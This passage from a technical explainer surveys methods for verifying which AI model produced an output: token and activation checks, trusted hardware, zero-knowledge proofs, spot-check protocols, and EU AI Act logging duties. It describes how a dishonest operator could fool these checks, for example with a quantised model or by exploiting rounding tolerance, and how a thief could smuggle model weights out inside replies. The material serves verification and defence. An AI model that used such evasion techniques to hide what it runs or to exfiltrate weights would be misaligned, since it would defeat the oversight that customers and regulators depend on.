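The model should pick "refuse". If the operator's reply has "refuse", the divergence is 0, and if it has "approve", the divergence is 0.30. Without the seed, "approve" would look normal, since the model gives it a 60% chance. Rounding might shift a total by 0.01, so an honest operator would pick a different token only when two totals were almost equal, and the divergence would then be tiny.

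Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights. In most of the honest runs, at least 98% of the tokens matched exactly, even on different chips. They then made changes that a dishonest or careless operator might make, such as quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits). A model with its weights cut from 16 bits to 4 still picked the same token about 92% of the time, so the verifier needs many tokens to tell it apart from the original. The table gives the AUC for the hardest of the three models.

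| Change | 30 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.867 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Stored results from earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 0.695 | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.515 | 0.556 | 0.702 |

An AUC of 0.999 covers every possible alarm setting, including some with too many false alarms to be useful. If the verifier tolerates at most 1% false alarms, the score for 4-bit weights is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.0 at 1,000 tokens. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the verifier had to allow for several types of chip. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, it could detect the change within a few thousand tokens.

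Averaging also hides rare faults. In one simulation, a bug made the software choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. On the hardest model, the average divergence did not reveal the bug, but counting only the largest divergences revealed it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

A simpler check, which needs no seed, averages how improbable the operator's tokens are under the reference model. An operator can defeat this by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until the average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this attack, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

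At temperature zero there is no random choice, so anyone can use Token-DiFR on an open-weight model without the operator's help. A November 2025 test covered five companies serving an 8-billion-weight Llama model, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to those of the full-precision model. Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A verifier therefore has to know exactly what text the operator puts before the customer's words, or it may mistake a different prompt for a different model.

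An operator could cheat by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs the operator to accept seeds and explain how its software uses them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that operators of open-weight models agree on one sampling method. They have not tested Token-DiFR on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. They think Token-DiFR could work there if the server recorded what happened to each draft token.

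### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Between input and output, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These change when someone alters the weights, even if the model still picks the same token, so an operator that sends activations with its replies gives the verifier much more evidence per token. But for 100,000 long requests to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the last layer's activations alone would fill 6.7 terabytes.

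*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this more than a thousandfold. Every 32 tokens, the operator's software takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so an honest verifier should get nearly the same 128. The software finds a polynomial that passes through all of them and sends its coefficients. With only two activations, say 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5, the polynomial would be the line 2x + 3, and the software would send 2 and 3. The verifier computes its own largest activations, puts their positions into the polynomial and checks that the results are close to its own values. The real method uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders to avoid further rounding, and takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

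The verifier compares the rough size of each of the 128 values and rejects the reply if more than 38 disagree. In honest runs with different chips and software, at most 28 disagreed. When the researchers added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 values disagreed. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, which also covered swapped models and changes between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The gap between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was much smaller, and Ong and colleagues think the method might tell them apart reliably only when both sides use the same chips and software. They also expect small changes from fine-tuning to be harder to detect.

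Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, uses random projections instead. The operator and the verifier generate the same random matrix P from a shared seed. The operator multiplies its list of activations, a, by P to get a much shorter list, and the verifier does the same with its own activations, â. They then compare the short lists:

distance = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the distances between the short lists are approximately the same as those between the full lists if the short lists are long enough. On the model in the table above, the method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens. With four tokens, it detected them with a false-alarm rate under 1%. It needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

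Fingerprints show that the genuine model processed the text, but not that it chose the words. An operator could have a small model write the reply, then run the genuine model over the finished text once to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the operator would have little reason to do this, since it would still have to run the expensive model. But they estimate that processing finished text is three to five times faster than writing it, so the operator could still save money. They therefore recommend using both fingerprints and Token-DiFR when a customer needs the most confidence. The small model would often pick the token that the seed requires, but less often than an honest run would, and Token-DiFR could detect the difference over enough tokens.

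### How many replies to check

As with receipts, the insurer can check a random sample. If 1% of the replies are wrong, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a good one. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which leaves the same 95% chance of finding at least one wrong reply. In general, if a share p of the replies is wrong and the insurer checks n of them,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

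To have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong reply, the insurer has to check about 3/p replies, where p is the fraction that are wrong. That means 30 checks if 10% of replies are wrong and 3,000 if 0.1% are. The total number of replies hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as good for ten million replies as for ten thousand. If all 300 pass, the insurer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of replies are wrong.

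The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which replies the insurer will check. Rerunning has an advantage over test prompts here, because the insurer can use its real claims and choose which replies to check after receiving them. If the method uses fingerprints, the operator has to send them before the insurer chooses. An operator could still cheat by serving the genuine model only to customers who set a seed, so it would help if many customers set one.

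The calculation also assumes that each check is reliable. If a check recognises only half of the wrong replies, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching one. Checks can also raise false alarms. At a rate of 1%, 300 checks on an honest operator would produce three false alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. The insurer would have to recheck the flagged replies with a more sensitive method before accusing the operator.

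If an operator sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model, averaging over all the tokens would dilute the evidence a hundredfold, so the insurer has to judge each reply separately. This is harder when replies are short. A reply that classifies a claim might have 30 tokens, and at that length Token-DiFR has an AUC of only 0.867 in the table above, even with 4-bit weights. The insurer would do better to ask for activation fingerprints, or to have the model explain its decision at greater length.

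The computing is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so checking 300 replies of 500 tokens each would cost less than a dollar at that rate. An operator that rechecked 1% of its own output would need only about 0.2–0.3% more computing. That share rises when customers send long documents and get short answers, because the verifier has to process the whole input again. The bigger expense is a machine that can hold the model. The largest models don't fit on a server with eight GPUs, and few insurers would rent two such servers to run a few hundred checks a month.

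### Who holds the weights of a closed model

All of this requires the reference weights. The insurer can download the weights of an open-weight model and check the developer's signature, but the developer of a closed model won't give its weights to customers.

The operator could check outputs itself on a separate server. This would help it find faults like those in Claude in 2025, but the insurer would have to trust the operator's report. An outside auditor could hold a copy of the model instead, but this would give thieves another place to steal it from. The auditor would also need the operator's system prompt and settings, and would have to update its copy with every release.

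A TEE offers a third option, since it can use the weights without showing them to the customer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE that works this way. It doesn't have to fit the whole model into the TEE, because it checks one part at a time:

1. Before it signs any contracts, the operator publishes a hash of the model. This is a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
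2. The operator divides the model's layers into blocks. While the model answers a request, the operator records the activations that pass from one block to the next, and sends the customer their hashes.
3. Later, the customer picks a block to check.
4. A TEE in the operator's data centre loads that block's weights and recorded activations and checks them against the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculation and compares the result with the record.
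5. The customer learns only whether the check passed.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks form a chain from the customer's input to the reply. On two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, recording made replies 4–15% slower and used up to 4 megabytes per request. Each check took 6–27 seconds.

AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning. For example, the insurer might pay an operator to train a model on old claims, but suspect the operator of stopping early. To make fine-tuning checkable, the operator divides the work by training step as well as by layer. Recording added 11–36% to the training time for the same two models and needed more than 130 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples.

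Spot checks are more likely to catch cheating that affects many blocks. If the operator skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 87% of the time. If the operator altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, the change could fit into one block, and the customer would have to check half the blocks for a 50% chance of finding it.

AFTUNE also has to tolerate rounding errors, and Jin and colleagues found that a dishonest operator could exploit this tolerance. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the errors were so large that someone could alter the activations enough to change the model's answer and still pass the check. Working out such an alteration would probably take too long for a live request, but they still recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check replies. These take twice the memory, and switching to them would add to the overhead of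 recording. The customer also has to trust a TEE in the operator's own building, where it could be physically attacked.

### Limiting what a thief can hide in replies

The same checks can protect the operator from theft. Someone who has broken into the operator's servers might smuggle out the model's weights a little at a time, hidden in replies to an accomplice posing as a customer. These replies can look normal, so a filter that searches for strange text may miss them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the thief has to change which tokens the model picks, which a verifier who knows the seed can detect.

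This check limits how much information can leave unnoticed. If a thief could choose freely from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token could carry 17 bits. A token carries no information if the check permits only one value, and one bit if it permits two. In the team's experiments, rounding left more than one permitted value for only about 2% of tokens. If each of those had two permitted values, the thief would get an average of 0.02 bits per token, roughly 0.1% of the 17 bits available without the check.

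In a test on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues measured an upper limit of just under 0.5% on the share of output that could carry stolen data, which would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. By a simplified estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte of replies a day would take over 200 days instead of one. By then, the operator might have found the break-in or replaced the model.

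The paper gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. For a service that produces a billion tokens a day, the first rate would mean up to 10 million false flags a day and the second 100,000. Either way, a security team would have to combine the flags by customer or by server. The best way to combine them depends on how the thief spreads out the stolen data, which the team can't know in advance.

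The limit applies only to weights smuggled out through replies. It doesn't cover weights stolen on a disk or copied through an employee's laptop. The operator also needs a complete log that the thief can't alter, a secret way of choosing which replies to check, and a verification server that the thief hasn't broken into. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping that server almost entirely disconnected from the network. This is practical because the server doesn't have to answer customers and can check the logs later, but the operator would then discover a theft only after some of the data had left. To stop suspicious replies from leaving, the operator would have to hold each reply back until the check had finished.

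## Cryptographic proofs that a model produced an output

Checking a closed model's output by rerunning the model requires either that someone besides the operator hold the weights or that the customer trust a TEE in the operator's building. A cryptographic proof requires neither. The operator does a large amount of extra computing to produce the proof, and the customer checks it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

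### What the operator has to prove

The operator first publishes a commitment to its weights, W. For an input x and a reply y, it then claims that

y = f(W, x)

where f is the complete procedure for turning the weights and the input into a reply. If the model picks tokens at random, f also needs the seed, and the operator shouldn't be free to choose it. Otherwise it could try one seed after another until the model refused a claim. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, derives the seed from a number that the client sends.

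Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means an honest operator can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means an operator whose claim is false has practically no chance of producing one. Zero knowledge means the insurer learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true, so the weights stay secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies these proofs to training, also calls for succinctness, meaning the proof's size and checking time should grow more slowly than the computation.

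### Turning a model into equations

The operator's software writes the computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. It must then show that it has a full set of intermediate results that satisfies every equation.

As in RSA, the numbers are remainders, here after division by a prime, which keeps them from growing without limit. A cheater could exploit this because some false equations become valid. If the prime were 97, for example, 10 × 10 = 3 would be valid because 100 leaves a remainder of 3. Solberg uses a prime of about 2 billion so that each number fits into 32 bits. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach about 500 million, so Solberg's system also has to prove that every value stays small enough not to wrap around.

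Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. The simplest check is Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose A holds the inputs, B holds the weights, and the operator claims that their product is C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
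```

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (3, 5).
2. It multiplies B by r and gets (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61).
3. It multiplies A by that result and gets (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379).
4. It multiplies C by r and gets (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379). The results agree, so C passes.

If the operator had sent 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 384 instead of 379. When the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes for at most one in p choices of r. The operator must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (3, 5), it could send a false bottom row of 48 and 47, which would pass because 48×3 + 47×5 is also 379.

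For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the test takes about 50 million.

Freivalds' test still needs all of B, which here means the weights. Many proof systems instead use the sumcheck protocol, which needs only one number calculated from them. Take the top-left entry of C, which is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The prover draws a line through 1 and 2, a(t) = 1 + t, and another through 5 and 7, b(t) = 5 + 2t. Setting t to 0 gives the first pair of numbers, and setting it to 1 gives the second. Multiplying the lines gives

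g(t) = 5 + 7t + 2t²

The prover sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. The verifier then picks a random t, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 275. Finally, the prover uses its commitments to show that a(10) = 11 and b(10) = 25, and 11 × 25 = 275.

A prover that claimed 20 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 5 + 7t + 3t², which gives 375 at t = 10. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t, so the cheating would almost certainly be caught. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds like this, because each round halves the number of terms. In practice, the prover gets its random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can produce the proof without the verifier, and a court could check it years later.

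### Why softmax costs more

Softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities, uses exponentials and division, which are awkward to write as sums and products. Proof systems therefore put the permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and prove that every pair the model used appears there. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the computation required grows with both the size of the table and the number of lookups.

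A lookup table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would have more than 4 billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting each input into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and looking them up separately. This is easy for exponentials, since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

The number of lookups is harder to reduce because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the comparisons. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a text of 16,384 tokens.

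### From 13 minutes to a few seconds

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which could prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The proof took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens and was less than 200 kB. A single pass is enough to check one new token, and a reply may have hundreds. In 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that proving 2,000 tokens of output would take about 23 days, or more than 16 minutes per token.

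Some of the next systems handled only small models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a single pass through GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU. GPT-2 has about 1% as many weights as zkLLM's largest model. Other systems began to prove a whole reply at once. Xia and colleagues report that one of these, DeepProve, reached 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2. By late 2026, systems including Attestable, FlashProve and Sable could prove the outputs of models with more than 30 billion weights.

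| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 110 tokens a second | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | 19 MB |
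| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 141 MB |

The proofs have grown partly because the commitments are different. zkLLM uses elliptic curves, which allow very short proofs but are vulnerable to a large quantum computer, while FlashProve and Sable use hashes. An operator can shrink a large proof by producing a second proof that the first one passes its check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this method to keep proofs for a DeepSeek model at a constant size. Solberg plans something similar but has built only part of it.

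Attestable's figures are the hardest to assess. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable called them early results when it launched in August, and the company published neither its proof system nor an analysis of that system's soundness.

FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, hides the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the model takes about 39 minutes, that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, and that checking a proof takes 21 seconds on a single CPU thread. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but they don't promise that the software people run matches the protocol exactly.

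FlashProve has limits that would matter to the insurer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is too few for a long claim file, and doesn't cover random sampling. The time an operator takes to produce a proof could also leak information about the weights. By default, a proof checks only one token of the reply. The insurer can ask for a check of every token, but that check also accepts some tokens that weren't the model's first choice, so a dishonest operator has some room to steer the answer.

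Sable's proofs cover every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. But they aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. This makes Sable suitable only for open-weight models, which the insurer could rerun for a small fraction of the cost of proving. A proof is still useful if the insurer has no machine that can hold the model, or needs evidence that someone else can check. Checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core.

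### Paying for proofs

Producing a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve needed about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary software, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Few customers would pay for that much computing on every reply, but an operator could produce proofs only for replies that the insurer picks afterwards. The operator would have to keep the inputs and seeds until the insurer had chosen. Solberg estimates that a proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for a random sample of 300 requests would cost about $19. If every customer wanted proofs for 1% of their replies, Sable would add 41–50% to the operator's computing.

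Operators also have to serve a different version of the model, because these systems prove calculations with whole numbers and so round differently from the software operators normally use. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 and the usual 16-bit model have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the usual versions on general-knowledge and arithmetic questions.

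Small differences add up over a reply. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagrees with the 16-bit version at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts. If the disagreements were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match at every token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in one test, none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model at every token. So an operator can't add exact proofs to its existing service, and the insurer would need to have tested the whole-number version in January.

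The proof also has to cover whatever the operator adds to the customer's input. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the proof to the whole API response, including a hidden prompt, the rules for stopping and any tool calls. Its proofs are 8 MiB, but its tests used Qwen models with only 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights.

### Checking one path through the computation

These proofs require a lot of computation, largely because they cover every step the model performs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of the model's layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with a few spot checks inside the model.

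Their protocol, from March 2026, treats the model as a network of nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The operator runs the model and commits to the trace, which is the list of every node's value. Both commitments use Merkle trees, so the operator can later reveal single entries.
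3. The verifier picks a random node in the output layer.
4. The operator reveals that node's value, its weights and the values that feed into it. The verifier redoes the node's calculation.
5. The verifier picks one of the nodes that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

If a node has weights 2 and −1 and receives 3 and 4, it should compute 2×3 − 1×4 = 2 before applying the activation function. If the operator ran a different model, the values in its trace won't fit the committed weights. Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking single nodes at random, but the mismatches tended to appear only in the later layers. A full path always passes through those layers and ends at the input, which the operator can't alter.

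On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The revealed entries took up about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for the zkLLM proof.

The guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, is much weaker. The check should catch an operator that runs a model whose outputs differ substantially from those of the correct model, but it isn't guaranteed to catch a lightly compressed copy. They tried to forge traces, for example by swapping the most and least likely tokens and then adjusting the inner values to fit. The check caught all of these forgeries, but a more sophisticated one might escape detection.

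If an operator changes a single node in a layer of 4,096, the path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. To catch the change with 95% probability, the verifier would need to check about 12,000 independent paths, which would eliminate most of the savings. The operator also has to reveal some of the model's weights at each check, so the protocol as it stands doesn't suit a closed model.

### Two servers and a referee

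A customer can get an exact answer with less computation if it can find two operators and is sure that at least one is honest. Both run the model on the same input. If they return the same reply, the customer accepts it. If they disagree, a referee finds the step where their calculations diverged.

Suppose the computation has a million steps. The referee asks both servers for a hash of their results after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first difference lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving the range this way until, after about 20 questions, only one step is left, then repeats that step to find which server gave a false result. Anchuri and colleagues include such a protocol in the same paper. The idea is older, and some blockchain systems already use it to settle disputes about transactions.

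In an open version, one operator publishes its result and anyone may challenge it before a deadline. This takes little extra computation when nobody objects, but a lack of challenges may only mean that nobody checked. A challenger needs the weights, a reason to spend money on rerunning other people's requests, and arithmetic that gives exactly the same numbers on both machines. Without matching arithmetic, the referee might rule against an honest server over a rounding error. *VeriLLM* (2025) points out that schemes based on repeated computation often depend on an honest majority, or on messages arriving within a known time.

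| Method | What the verifier has to assume | What gets past it | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | The cryptography and the checking software are sound | Practically no false claim | About 40–95 times the original run |
| One random path | The operator cheats by running a clearly different model | Small or carefully placed changes | Milliseconds |
| Two servers | At least one is honest, and both compute identical numbers | A false reply that both servers agree on | A second run, and a short dispute if they disagree |
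| Open challenge | Someone honest has the weights and objects in time | A false reply that nobody reruns | A rerun by each challenger |

For a closed model, the insurer may struggle to find a second server independent of the operator. Of these methods, only a full proof keeps the weights secret and works between two parties who don't trust each other.

### Outside the equation

All four methods compare a reply with a model specified in advance, usually through a commitment. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and recompute Sable's commitment. For a closed model, the insurer has only a number from the operator and needs some reason to believe that this number represents the model the insurer tested in January, such as proofs for the January replies.

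Even then, the proof does not show whether the weights are any good. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that should stop a car at stop signs. A proof can show that the program produced its decision from the camera's data, but the program may still fail to recognise the signs. Similarly, if the January model wrongly refuses certain flood claims, the operator can produce a valid proof for each refusal.

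The operator can also run other computations alongside the proved one. Zero knowledge hides the operator's weights from the customer, but the operator still sees the insurer's claims and could store them or pass them to a second model. As with attestation, a treaty inspector would learn nothing about what the company's other machines were running. If an agent issues an instruction to pay a garage €1,740, the proof covers only the text of that instruction. The insurer would have to ask its bank whether the payment went out once, twice or not at all.

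## Proving that a running system meets a rule

The evidence described so far can show who runs a system, which model it uses and how that model produced a reply, but regulators mostly want to know whether the system, and the company behind it, follow a rule. Some rules, such as a ban on payments above €2,000, are easy to translate into a computation, but laws contain few rules like that.

### What the law asks for

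The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for systems already in use, though most apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes setting the price of a person's health insurance but not sorting car and travel claims. If the insurer buys a pricing system from the operator, the operator is the "provider" under the Act because it sells the system under its own name, and the insurer is the "deployer" because it uses the system in its work.

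A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to help people notice risks and substantial modifications. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since Anthropic took at least that long to find the January incident in its hacking tests. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the insurer to put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and stop using it if the insurer has reason to think it poses a risk. As a financial company, the insurer can meet the monitoring duty by following its sector's governance rules.

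The provider has to monitor the system too. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires it to collect and analyse performance data under a written plan for as long as the system is in use.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it finds a likely causal link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, slow detection doesn't breach it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip 81 days after the model sent it, but only nine days after finding it. Until the provider has told the authorities, it also may not alter the system in a way that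 could obscure the cause, so it may have to notify them before undoing a faulty system prompt.

Much of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* takes this to mean that providers of AI in some regulated products have had to monitor their systems and report incidents since that date. That reading is awkward, because the rules that define which of those products are high-risk don't apply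 until 2028. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

American duties are more scattered, and federal ones often apply only to one type of product. For example, the maker of an AI medical device has to tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York City's rule on automated hiring tools comes closest of these to a certificate with an expiry date. Since 2023, it has let employers use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

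### What software can check

Most of these duties have one part that software can check and another that takes judgement.

| Duty | Software can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for six months | Whether old entries are still there and unaltered | Whether this use calls for longer |
| Log events that point to risks | Whether entries contain the expected fields | Whether those are the right fields |
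| Have competent people oversee the system | Whether a named person opened the case before the decision went out | Whether that person understood it and was free to disagree |
| Monitor performance | Whether the planned tests ran, and the scores | Whether the tests measure what matters |
| Report serious incidents | The number of days between two dated records | Whether the incident was serious, and whether the system caused it |

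The more specific a rule is, the more of it software can check. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists what the log must record: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A program can check the log for each of these. For other high-risk systems, the article gives only the purposes of the log.

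Human oversight is the hardest duty to document. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies against relying on an organisation chart. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, the conditions under which they must step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures, according to the paper, come from confusion over who was responsible for what. For example, a claims handler might assume that the model has checked a medical report, while the model's instructions are written as if she has checked it. Every log entry can then be correct even though nobody has read the report.

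For such questions, the Act relies on officials who can investigate. When the same company makes both a system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system. The Office can enter the company's premises, question staff, order the company to keep data, and fine it for supplying false information. These powers also make an operator's own records somewhat more believable, because the operator can now be fined for false ones.

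### Tying a test result to a running system

None of the duties above requires proof that the tested system is the one in use. A compliance certificate could provide that link. Take a rule for the claims model: it may wrongly refuse at most 2% of valid claims. An independent assessor runs the test and signs a statement like this:

```
system      claims-sorter
weights     hash 4a7f...
software    measurement 37c0...
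prompt      hash b912...
test        wrongful-refusals, version 3, hash e05d...
result      4 wrong refusals in 500 valid claims (limit 2%): pass
tested      1 July 2026
expires     1 October 2026
```

Before sending any claims, the insurer's software verifies the assessor's signature on the certificate, checks that the certificate hasn't expired or been revoked, and requests a fresh attestation from the operator's machine. It then compares the hashes in the attestation with those in the certificate. If the operator has loaded other weights or edited the system prompt, the hashes won't match.

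The certificate is only as reliable as the test. Four errors in 500 is 0.8%, well under the limit, but some of that could be luck. If the true error rate were 2%, the model would make four or fewer errors 2.8% of the time, and five or fewer 6.5% of the time. An assessor that tolerates a 5% risk of passing such a model should therefore fail one that makes five errors, even though its measured error rate is only 1%.

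### Attestable Audits, step by step

An operator may not want to give an assessor its model's weights, and an assessor may not want to give the operator its test questions, since the operator could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by putting the weights and the questions together inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the operator sends it in encrypted form to a TEE that compresses it. The TEE signs a statement that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
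2. A fresh TEE starts and proves which software it is running. The operator sends it the encrypted model, and the assessor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest. Only the overall score comes out. The TEE signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the result in a public log.
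4. To serve customers, another TEE fetches that result from the log and includes it in its own attestation. It then loads the operator's model, and stops if the hash differs from the audited one.
5. The customer sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply.

The customer could keep the last statement as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident to show that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

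A prototype ran a Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model had 8 billion weights, each compressed to 4 bits. Three tests, with 500 prompts each, covered general knowledge, summarising, and whether the model gave toxic replies. The same tests also ran outside the enclave, on an ordinary processor and on a GPU.

| | TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
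| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Auditing in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as running the model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a 21.7-fold overhead, but that figure matches the gap between an ordinary processor and the GPU, before the TEE roughly doubles the cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. Nearly all of that time is due to the lack of a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves can't use. The team expected a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost about five times the normal amount. Asad and Grunseid later measured much smaller losses on such GPUs, so cost is probably no longer the main obstacle.

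Compression is a bigger problem because the protocol lets an operator audit the compressed model and serve the full one, on the grounds that the audit is a good approximation. The signed link proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two scored 51.4% and 58.9% on general knowledge, partly because they ran with different context sizes. An insurer should want the audit to cover the version it will use.

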